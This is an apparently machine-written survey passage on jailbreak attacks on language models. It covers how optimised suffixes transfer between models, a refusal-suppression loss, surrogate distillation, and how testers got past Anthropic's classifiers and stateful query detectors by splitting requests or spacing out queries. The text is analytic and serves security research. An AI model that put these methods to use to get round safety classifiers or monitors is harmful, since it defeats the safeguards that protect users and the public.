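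They proposed testing this with imitations of other closed models. In one such test in their paper, suffixes optimised on Llama models trained on Claude's outputs had a higher average success rate across a group of black-box models than suffixes from other surrogates. The explanation predicts that these suffixes would work better on Claude in particular, but the average doesn't show whether they did. Imitation of ChatGPT also doesn't explain why Vicuna's suffixes worked on Google's PaLM 2. Zou and colleagues suggested that some transfer may be normal between any models trained on similar text.

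### Failures to transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, first circulated as *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They tested whether optimised strings transferred among 13 open-weight models and found transfer "poor and inconsistent".

The outcome depended on how developers had trained the models to refuse. Models fine-tuned on examples of good replies, such as Vicuna, refused many harmful requests but were highly susceptible to optimised strings. Most strings found on these models also worked on new requests from five different domains. Other models had been trained with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. Meade and colleagues found these models extremely hard to jailbreak even with strings optimised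 directly on them, so the surrogate alone can't explain a failure to transfer to them.

Their result is hard to reconcile with the 84% success rate that Zou and colleagues achieved with GCG by optimising a suffix directly on Llama-2-Chat, a model trained on preferences. GCG's success rate varies a lot between runs, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Image jailbreaks have transferred even less well. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that attackers with access to a model's weights could easily find images that made it produce toxic text. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tried to make such images work across more than 40 models that accept both pictures and text, varying the language model, the component that processes the image, the training data and the optimisation method. No combination produced broad transfer.

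They had partial success transferring attacks between models that started from identical parameters, when one had received additional training. But transfer failed when one model had one stage of vision-language training and the other had two. They concluded that the way a model passes image information to its language component matters greatly for transfer. They also suggested that an image may give the attacker too many adjustable values. A search over hundreds of thousands of pixel values can find an image that exploits details of one model, while a 20-token suffix leaves less room for this.

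A suffix can also fail on a close relative of the model it was optimised on. In *Snare* (2026), which describes a defence, suffixes optimised on three families of open-weight models worked well on the original models, but their success rate dropped to zero after the defenders fine-tuned a small set of added weights. This fine-tuning was designed to resist such attacks, so a provider's ordinary fine-tuning might have a much smaller effect.

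### Aiming at refusal itself

Huang, Shah and colleagues found in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2025) that an attacker can get a widely transferable suffix without optimising it on several requests or models at once. They ran GCG separately for each of 50 harmful requests and tried each resulting suffix on all 50. On Llama-2, the suffixes worked on 34% of the requests they were optimised for, but the best suffix worked on 88% of all 50. The best transfer rate to Vicuna rose from 50% to 94% in the same way. Fewer than one suffix in ten was widely effective.

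Huang and colleagues suspected that the good suffixes were switching off refusal in general, while the others only pushed the model towards one particular opening. They therefore built refusal into the loss. Earlier research had found a "refusal direction" in models' activations, calculated by comparing the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. A model is likely to refuse a prompt whose activations point strongly in this direction. The new loss was

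(1 − β) · [−log p(wanted reply)] + β · Σ (r · h)²

where r is the refusal direction, h the activations at the last input token, and the sum runs over the model's layers. The number β sets the balance between the terms, and 0.75 worked best. For the wanted reply, the researchers used what the model wrote when they removed the refusal direction from its activations.

An attacker needs the surrogate's weights to compute this loss, but nothing from the target. Huang and colleagues made all their attacks on Llama-3, chose the best suffix on one set of 50 requests, and used it once on each of 50 others. They tried the refusal term with GCG and with AutoDAN, the genetic algorithm, which starts from a hand-written jailbreak:

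| Attack made on Llama-3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GCG with the refusal term | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| AutoDAN with the refusal term | 90% | 52% | 76% | 86% |

The last attack also succeeded on 48% of requests to o1-preview, 54% of those to o1-mini and 66% of those to o3-mini, three of OpenAI's early reasoning models. Suffixes made with GCG and the refusal term transferred to Vicuna and Mistral at least 82% of the time, but to Llama-2 only 8%.

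The attack in *Don't Say No* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2025) also suppresses refusals, and the paper reports that it transfers to black-box models. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still describes transfer between models as limited and aims to improve it by removing unnecessary constraints from the search.

*TAO-Attack* (2026) reports an 82% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo with a single suffix optimised on Vicuna-7B. The same suffix beat earlier methods on GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2 Flash, but its success rates on these models remained low. In *SALSA* (2026), the attacker trains a generator on suffixes optimised against Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, then uses the generator's suffixes on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. A competing method's success on GPT-4o depended sharply on which open-weight models its suffixes came from.

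The choice of surrogate also mattered in *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025), where the attacker wanted longer, more expensive replies rather than forbidden ones. Suffixes optimised on Llama lengthened o3-mini's output by 245 tokens, and those optimised on Qwen lengthened it by 596.

All the closed models in these tests are at least a generation behind those that OpenAI and Google offered in 2026. Success rates against GPT-4o may not hold for GPT-6 Astra, which was trained differently and has different safeguards. For systems with several safeguards, *STACK* reports a 33% success rate for an attack prepared without access to the target system, compared with 71% for an attacker who could query it.

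### Strings and sentences

Much of the success on GPT-4o came from the hand-written jailbreak that AutoDAN starts with. Without the refusal term, AutoDAN succeeded 56% of the time and GCG 2%. The two methods also search differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, but it suggests that plain language transfers better than an optimised string of tokens.

This may be because a jailbreak in ordinary English relies on the model's ability to follow instructions, which every chatbot has, while a string of apparent nonsense may rely on how a particular model represents those tokens. The distinction isn't absolute, since Zou and colleagues found readable fragments in some of their suffixes, including an instruction close to the goal of the search. They had the impression that such fragments were more common when they optimised on several requests and models.

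Prompts written in plain language don't transfer to every model either. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote a prompt by hand that worked on every request to GPT-3.5 Turbo but on none to Llama-2. Developers can also train a model against familiar jailbreaks, and Huang and colleagues argue that commercial models are mainly designed to stop human-written attacks that follow known templates.

Attacks written in plain language can also fit a surrogate too closely. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) describes an attacker model that learns to lead a target towards a forbidden answer over several turns. Penalising it for provoking refusals raised its average success rate on Qwen2.5-7B, the model it had trained against, from 87.8% to 90.8%, but lowered its success on other models. With the penalty, it learned to make aggressive requests earlier in the conversation, which helped against Qwen but apparently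 not against the others.

### What a transfer rate counts

Suppose an attacker has 50 suffixes, each of which works on 10% of requests. If the attacker tries them all on the same 50 requests, the best one will typically appear to work on about 20%, just by chance. If a request counts as a success when any of the 50 suffixes works on it, the success rate can rise to 99.5%, as with repeated tries, even though each suffix still works on only 10% of requests.

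Huang and colleagues avoided the first problem in their tests on closed models by using new requests. But in their earlier test of GCG's suffixes, they chose the best suffix for each target using the same 50 requests on which they report its success. An attacker would need 2,500 queries to the target to make that choice. Chance can't explain a rise from 34% to 88%, and some requests reliably produced better suffixes than others in repeated runs. But an attacker who can't test the suffixes on the target might pick a bad one.

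They also report that trying all 50 suffixes on each request raised the success rate on o1-mini from 54% to 88%. On o3-mini, AutoDAN with the refusal term did better than a rival method called SCAV when each used one suffix, with success rates of 66% and 40%, but SCAV did slightly better when each used 50, with 80% to AutoDAN's 78%.

Repeated sampling has a similar effect. Zou and colleagues took one reply per prompt from the GPT and Claude models but eight from PaLM 2, and counted a success if any of the eight was harmful. Since the attacker could try four suffixes, the 66% success rate for PaLM 2 is based on up to 32 replies per request, compared with up to four for GPT-4.

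The measured success rate also depends on the requests and the judge. When Huang and colleagues tested the same suffixes on another benchmark with a different judge, the rate fell from 76% to 56% on GPT-4o and from 52% to 26% on GPT-4, but only from 90% to 88% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They believed their judges missed some successes, especially replies in foreign languages or code.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason the choice of requests matters so much. In its experiments, transfer success correlated strongly with how much the request alone activates the refusal direction. It also correlated with how far the suffix pushes the activations away from that direction and how far it shifts them in unrelated directions. Similarity in meaning between requests mattered little. A benchmark full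 of requests that the target barely refuses will therefore make any suffix look more transferable.

Small tests also add uncertainty. If an attack succeeds on 38 of 50 requests, its measured success rate is 76%, but the true rate could easily be 12 percentage points higher or lower.

### When a surrogate is worth having

A surrogate is most useful when the attacker has many inputs to disguise. Papernot and colleagues trained one with 800 queries to Amazon's classifier, then used it to alter 10,000 images without further searching on the target. Against a chatbot, a good universal suffix can likewise be reused on many requests without a new search for each. A surrogate also helps when the provider bans accounts after a few suspicious queries, or when the target returns only one bit and a direct search would take hundreds of thousands of queries.

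A surrogate can help even an attacker who already has the target's parameters. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on slightly altered images to make it more robust. Attacks that followed the classifier's own gradient then succeeded 10.1% of the time, while attacks made on a surrogate succeeded 38.5% of the time. The training had made the classifier's gradient misleading close to ordinary images without removing the errors further away. After training on larger changes, both attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time.

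For a single request to a chatbot that replies in text, querying the chatbot directly often works better than relying on a suffix prepared in advance. An attack such as PAIR can use each refusal to revise its prompt, up to a limit of 90 queries. Trying 50 prepared suffixes takes roughly as many queries, but the attacker doesn't use the replies to improve the next attempt.

An attacker who can make some queries to the target can combine them with transfer. Hayase and colleagues did much better when they used a surrogate model to shortlist candidates to try on the target than when they relied on transfer alone.

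## What does an attacker learn from the fact that models are built alike?

An attacker who has never used a closed model can still predict a lot about it, because its developer probably trained it in much the same way that other developers train theirs. These predictions help the attacker decide which prompts to try and which open-weight model to practise on.

We can describe this knowledge as a prior, the probability that an attacker gives to each way the target might behave before observing it. Suppose that a certain jailbreak works on 10% of all models, and that the attacker tries it on an open-weight model and succeeds. Suppose also that, with probability s, the target reacts to the jailbreak exactly as this first model does, because the two share whatever makes it work or fail. Otherwise the two models are unrelated. The chance that the jailbreak works on the target is then

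s + (1 − s) · 10%

If s is 0, the attacker learns nothing from a success on the first model, and the chance that the jailbreak works on the target is still 10%. If s is 0.5, the chance rises to 55%. With the same s, a jailbreak that failed on the first model has only a 5% chance on the target, so the attacker can drop it without querying the target. s is likely to be larger when developers share more data and methods.

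### Monoculture in software and in decisions

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) raised this concern about ordinary software in *CyberInsecurity*, which argued that Microsoft's dominance was a security risk. According to Route Fifty's *Microsoft and cotton* (2003), they reasoned that when most computers run one company's software, the same worms and viruses can attack them all. They compared this to farming, where new strains of cotton had helped against the boll weevil, and recommended a mix of operating systems. The digital rights group EDRi reports that they also wanted governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy.

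An attack that works on one copy of a program will usually work on every identical copy, so s is close to 1. Language models from different developers have different weights and can be more or less alike.

Economists and computer scientists later applied the word "monoculture" to decision-making algorithms. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that if many firms use the same algorithm to choose job candidates, for example, their decisions can be worse on average, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own method. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) studied whether systems with shared components fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, but the results for systems built on the same large pre-trained model were mixed.

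Some later work finds less harm in sharing an algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that the loss to society is limited in one model of a hiring market. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared algorithm can be at least as accurate as a variety of algorithms if it combines the judgements of several. But unlike the job candidates in these models, an attacker searches for the algorithm's mistakes, so a shared mistake that rarely matters in ordinary use can still matter a great deal for security.

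### Shared mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. It used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
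| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The chance figures assume that a model that misses the right answer picks among the wrong ones at random. This exaggerates the contrast, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and two people who had never met would also tend to choose the same ones.

On the HuggingFace leaderboard, the rate at which two models agreed on their mistakes was 6.6 percentage points higher if they came from the same company and 7.6 points higher if they had the same base architecture. On both leaderboards, more accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for the other factors they measured. If more accurate models also share more weaknesses to jailbreaks, an attacker's experience with one strong model may become more useful against others as models improve.

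### Where the similarity comes from

Most developers use the same public web text, the transformer design and similar methods for teaching models to refuse. Kim and colleagues cite work which found that a model's answers vary less after training on human preferences, but this is about variety within one model, not between models. An attacker can also learn something from the type of safety training, since Meade and colleagues found that optimised jailbreak strings rarely worked on models trained on preferences.

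A shared base model gives the attacker much stronger evidence. On Helm, when the text-only Llama 3.1 model and a related Llama 3.2 model that accepts images both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Attackers may not always know about such relationships. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

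Different products can also share a safety classifier. Anyone can build Llama Guard into a product, and an attacker who recognises it can practise on a private copy. But an attacker usually doesn't know which classifier a product uses, and Anthropic and OpenAI have their own.

Models also become more alike when developers train them on each other's outputs. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that models from different companies gave similar replies, and suggested that this kind of training and shared sources of data might be among the reasons. They could not test either explanation because the companies keep the details of training private.

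### Similar replies

Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan, and collected 50 replies per request from each model. They converted the replies into embeddings and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Replies to the same request from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Replies to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

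Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison is weak, because two replies to the same request will share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. They measured pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, a level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than it first appeared.

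The two groups also disagree about a well-known example from the original study. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models seemed to compare it only to a river or a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and found many other comparisons, but 80.5% of the replies still mentioned a river. Anyone who had seen a few replies from one of these models could have guessed what the others would probably write.

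### How similar models share jailbreaks

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested directly whether models share weaknesses, which ordinary replies don't show. It covered 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Applying 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests gave 10,329 prompts, and each model replied to every prompt ten times.

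A judge model scored each reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful). The average of the ten scores was the jailbreak's strength on that model, and the jailbreak counted as successful if the highest score was at least 0.5. It was worth collecting ten replies because the scores for nearly one prompt in five ranged all the way from 0 to 1.

To measure how similar two models were, Angell and colleagues gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. They recorded the activations at each prompt's last token, about 80% of the way through each model's layers. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model, called its nearest neighbours, and counted how many of these the two models shared.

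A small example uses four prompts and only one neighbour for each:

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Tax form | Invoice | Invoice |
| Invoice | Tax form | Cake recipe |

Each model links every prompt to its neighbour, for four links per model. The two models share three links and have five different links in all, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. The measure uses only which prompts are close together, so it can compare models whose lists of activations have different lengths.

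Angell and colleagues then asked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model (the source) predicted its success on another (the target). They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts success no better than chance, and 1 means that every successful prompt was stronger on the source than every failed one.

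Pairs of very similar models never had a low AUROC, but less similar pairs could have a high or a low one. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the AUROC followed similarity much more closely and rose fairly steadily with it. Angell and colleagues take this as a sign that the pattern is stronger in larger models. The evidence for that is thin, though, because only six of the 20 models were that large. Those six form just 15 different pairs, and three of them are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. The full set of 380 pairs also counts each combination twice, once for each direction of transfer.

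A high AUROC means that the attacker knows which prompts to try first, which is valuable when the target's provider is watching for suspicious queries. The AUROC can be high even when few jailbreaks transfer. If a target resisted all but 20 of the 10,329 prompts, and those 20 were the strongest on the source, the AUROC would be 1 even though only 0.2% of the prompts worked.

The attacker can't calculate another model's similarity to a closed model, because that requires the closed model's activations. At best, they can guess it from what they know of the closed model's origins. The platonic representation hypothesis, proposed in 2024, would make such guesses easier. It holds that models trained on different data for different purposes are converging on similar internal representations of the world. If the hypothesis is right, any two capable models will represent the world in largely similar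 ways. Angell and colleagues took their similarity measure from the paper that proposed the hypothesis, and they consider their results consistent with it. But they rarely saw a similarity above 0.5 among their 20 models, so the convergence is far from complete.

### Making a surrogate more similar

An attacker who lacks a similar model may be able to make one by distillation, which means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Papernot and colleagues did something close to this when they trained a surrogate on MetaMind's labels. Angell and colleagues asked whether a student would pick up the teacher's weaknesses without seeing how the teacher responds to anything harmful.

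They collected a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and trained a student from another family to imitate them. This kind of training can weaken a model's refusals, so they added 5,120 refusals that the student had written before training. A provider whose model served as the teacher would have received no harmful requests.

They did this with three pairs: Llama 3.1 8B as teacher for Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B for Llama 3.2 3B, and Gemma 2 27B for Qwen 2.5 14B. In the last pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models shared about 44 of each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours before training and about 59 after. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by between 0.10 and 0.12. Most of the increase came early in training, so fewer than 52,000 answers might have been enough. Distilling one Llama model into another had almost no effect, perhaps because they were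 already about as similar as their sizes allowed.

Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher. This was true in all three pairs, both for the fixed collection of jailbreaks and for new suffixes optimised on the student with GCG. The improvement for the new suffixes was greatest with the larger students.

Angell and colleagues conclude that the increased similarity caused the increased transfer. Their experiment supports this better than the comparison of 20 models does, because they changed the student and left the target alone. But training on 52,000 answers changes a student in other ways too, and transfer did not follow the similarity curve exactly. A useful comparison would be a student trained on a different teacher's answers. If its jailbreaks also worked better on the original target, the training itself could be the cause. The experiment covered only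 three pairs, with one set of training settings and one method of optimising new attacks, and every teacher was an open-weight model.

### Reports of distillation from closed models

In 2026, providers of closed models reported distillation on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The smallest alleged campaign would have collected almost three times as many answers as Angell and colleagues used for each student.

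More accusations followed. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a letter to two US senators in which Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges between April and June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Google reported a single campaign of over 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI said in September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and had linked the core of the campaign to people connected with Moonshot.

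These are the providers' own claims, and outsiders can't check most of them. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has independently published server logs or training data that would establish the latest allegations, and similar outputs alone don't prove distillation. Moonshot has denied developing its models this way, and China's government has rejected the accusations. US companies may also copy Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* cites a press report that the US company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data.

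Several of the accused companies release their models' weights. If the accusations are true, an attacker may be able to download a model that has learned from Claude or GPT without querying either one. That would repeat, with much stronger models, what Zou and colleagues suspected of Vicuna and ChatGPT.

However, such a model may be a poor guide to what the original refuses. Anthropic says the campaigns mainly targeted coding, reasoning and tool use, and that models distilled this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* makes the same point about safeguards. If a surrogate answers every harmful request, the attacker can't use it to learn which prompts overcome a refusal. This is a good reason to mix refusals into the training data, as Angell and colleagues did. An attacker could do the same with a downloaded model. Anthropic reports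 no test of whether jailbreaks transfer from the accused companies' models to Claude.

### When similarity misleads

In the study by Angell and colleagues, some of the less similar pairs still had a high AUROC, so low similarity doesn't always protect a model. This may be because many of the 33 strategies exploit abilities most chatbots share, such as playing a role or decoding a message. An attacker who skipped every target that seemed unlike the surrogate would miss some easy ones.

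High similarity also does not always lead to transfer. Angell and colleagues measured similarity using only harmless prompts, so that refusals would not affect the measure. Two models can therefore score as very similar even if their developers trained them to refuse in different ways. The defensive fine-tuning in *Snare*, for instance, made existing suffixes useless, and the 20 models in the similarity study had no comparable defence. A prior based on ordinary models can be badly wrong when a developer has done something unusual.

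An attacker also learns nothing about a separate safety classifier from the similarity of two language models. Angell and colleagues recommend such classifiers partly for this reason. They argue that an attacker can always improve a surrogate by distillation, however well the developer trains the model, but that the developer can inspect and update a separate classifier without changing the model.

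### What diversity would cost

Geer and colleagues wanted more variety in software, and Microsoft later added some within a single product. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* reports that in 2006 Microsoft announced code-scrambling for Windows Vista to make worms and viruses less effective. Scrambling works because many attacks depend on where a program keeps things in memory, and the program still runs correctly if those locations change. A jailbreak depends on what the model has learned, so rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour would not stop it.

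Changing the prompt is a cheap way to add variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it reliably makes a model's replies more diverse, but more varied metaphors don't imply different weaknesses. Making models differ in what they have learned would probably require different training data or methods, which is expensive and may reduce quality. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, so a developer who wanted a model with unusual errors might have to accept a less accurate one.

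Whether variety helps also depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose ten companies each run a chatbot, and any given jailbreak has a 10% chance of working on each. If the chatbots are identical, a jailbreak has a 10% chance of defeating all ten and a 90% chance of defeating none. If the chatbots are unrelated, a jailbreak will almost never defeat all ten, but it has a 65% chance of working on at least one. Variety therefore protects against an attacker who wants to break many systems at once, such as the author of a worm, but it makes things easier for one who wants a single harmful answer and doesn't care which chatbot gives it.

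Variety is more clearly useful within a single system, where the attacker has to get past several parts. If a prompt has a 10% chance of getting past the model and an independent 10% chance of getting past the filter, it gets past both 1% of the time. If the two always fail on the same prompts, the chance is still 10%.

A filter from a different company may still fail on some of the same inputs as the model it protects. Kim and colleagues found that when one language model grades another, it often accepts wrong answers because it would have made the same mistakes. The effect was particularly strong between models from the same company, but it also occurred across companies. A developer who fine-tunes a copy of its chatbot to serve as the filter saves the cost of a second model, but the copy may have many of the same weaknesses.

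## Does it help to keep details secret or to limit queries?

A provider can deny an attacker the design of its defences, the feedback that each query returns, and the chance to send more queries. Kerckhoffs's principle covers only the design, and implies that a good defence should still work after its design is published. Withholding feedback, as OpenAI did when it restricted logprobs, usually forces the attacker to send more queries. This helps most if the provider also notices the extra queries and cuts the attacker off.

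### A public test

Anthropic's safety classifiers for Claude have had the most thorough public test. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier checks what the user sends and another checks what the model writes. Both train on many example prompts and replies that Claude writes from a "constitution", a list of what is and isn't allowed, such as recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The examples include translations into other languages and imitations of known jailbreaks.

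In a first trial, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to jailbreak a prototype, and none found a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power. Anthropic then built a version that needed less and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the computing power needed by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

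In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded version of Claude for a week. The 339 participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, in more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak. Another used a borderline one, which had to be changed for some questions and for parts of the last answer. The other two got answers to every question, but not with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered universal.

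Anthropic had published its general method by then, so the participants knew the outline of the design. They still needed about 75,000 chats for each complete success. We can't tell how much harder secrecy would have made the attack, because no comparable group tried it without this information.

The participants had two advantages that a real attacker would lack. They learned from an automatic grader whether a reply was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could investigate users who kept triggering the classifiers and update them when it found a weakness.

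Simon Willison objected on his weblog that a universal jailbreak was the wrong thing to look for, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic's chart gives him some support, as it shows 339 people passing the first question and four passing the last. However, 339 is also the total number of participants, so Anthropic may not have counted people who failed the first question.

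### The redesign of 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers got past the 2025 design. Some split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to put together. Others had the model disguise its reply so that the output classifier, which never saw the prompt, couldn't recognise it. These methods also made the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2%, one to 32.3% and the other to 49%.

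The researchers, all at Anthropic, first replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. This was more robust but took 50% more compute. They then put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it, so that the exchange classifier had to read only about 10% of the traffic.

In the final version, a linear probe does the first check. It computes a weighted sum of the activations that Claude already produces while writing, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sent about 5.5% of live traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combined the two scores. The probe and this classifier made less similar errors than two separate classifiers did, so each was more likely to catch what the other missed.

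Paid testers tried to get each version to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded each reply by how many topics it covered from a list of what a full answer would contain, following the method of the paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it drew out answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, which partly meets Willison's objection.

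| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to their own exchange classifier. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the 2025 design.

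The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Testing of the final version found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the 2025 design's rate, we would expect 3.7, but a system no better than that design would still have one or none about 12% of the time. At the exchange classifier's rate, we would expect 1.8, so finding one doesn't show that the final version is more robust than the exchange classifier. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests.

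No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours. The paid testers also found none for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The automated attack by Davies and colleagues succeeded against the classifiers in use on 27 November 2025. Anthropic began testing the final version on live traffic four days later, so we can't tell from that attack how well the final version would resist.

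### Looking for attacks across queries

These classifiers judge one conversation at a time. But an attacker who searches by trial and error also leaves a pattern across many queries, and researchers studying image classifiers have tried to detect it since 2019. They use what they call stateful defences, which keep a record of earlier queries.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the first one. It works in four steps:

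1. A neural network converts each image into a short list of numbers, chosen so that images that look alike get similar lists.
2. The defence stores these lists for each account.
3. It calculates the average distance between a new image and the 50 most similar earlier ones.
4. If the distance is below a threshold, the provider closes the account.

The researchers set the threshold so that the defence would flag 0.1% of ordinary images. One label-only attack needed about 325,000 queries and set off 6,377 detections, and the attack by Brendel and colleagues needed 14,720 and set off 288. Both set off about one detection for every 51 queries, which is close to the fastest rate possible because the defence needs 50 earlier images for comparison. The attacks still succeeded every time, but the attacker would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts. The researchers also disguised the queries,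 for example by changing the brightness of each image at random, but these attacks still set off at least 100 detections on average.

An attacker with many accounts can spread the queries among them, as *Blacklight* (2020) pointed out. The paper described a defence that keeps one record of queries for all users and rejects queries similar to earlier ones instead of closing accounts. In the paper's tests, the usual black-box attacks never succeeded against this defence.

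Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) defeated Blacklight and three similar defences in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*. Their attacker first sends variations of an image and uses the rejections to find the smallest change that the defence accepts. The attacker then runs an ordinary black-box attack, keeping its queries at least that far apart and replacing any that the defence rejects. On several datasets, this raised success rates from almost 0% against the best defences to almost 100% against all four.

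A provider could respond by rejecting less similar queries too, but honest users also send similar images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing queries one pair at a time causes both the false alarms and the vulnerability to such attacks.

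### For and against secrecy

The attack by Feng and colleagues supports Carlini and colleagues' 2019 argument against relying on a secret design. The attacker didn't know at first whether the provider used a defence, or which one, but gradually worked this out from rejected test queries. Feng and colleagues also describe a simple test for whether a provider keeps separate records for each account. The attacker repeats one image until the defence rejects it, then sends the same image from a second account to see whether it is rejected there too.

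Secrecy also keeps out people who would report weaknesses. Anthropic held its public test partly to collect data for improving the classifiers.

Secrecy can still be reasonable as one layer of defense, and some of the same researchers have argued for it. Carlini and Wagner, with Chen, suggested that a provider should sometimes wait for a random number of further queries before closing an account, so that the attacker can't tell which query gave them away. This is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle because the random number works a little like a key. The provider can easily choose a new number for each account, but its way of measuring similarity is the same for everyone and harder to replace.

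Davies and colleagues instead kept parts of the attack secret, withholding their code, the strings they had found and several details of the method. They then watched experienced engineers try to rebuild the attack from the public description, and found that the engineers would have needed to do substantial further research. The delay this causes gives providers time to respond, and the researchers had told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack at least six weeks before publishing. But they thought capable attackers were probably already exploring similar ideas, and recommended several layers of defence because they expected some to fail.

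### The cost of being flagged

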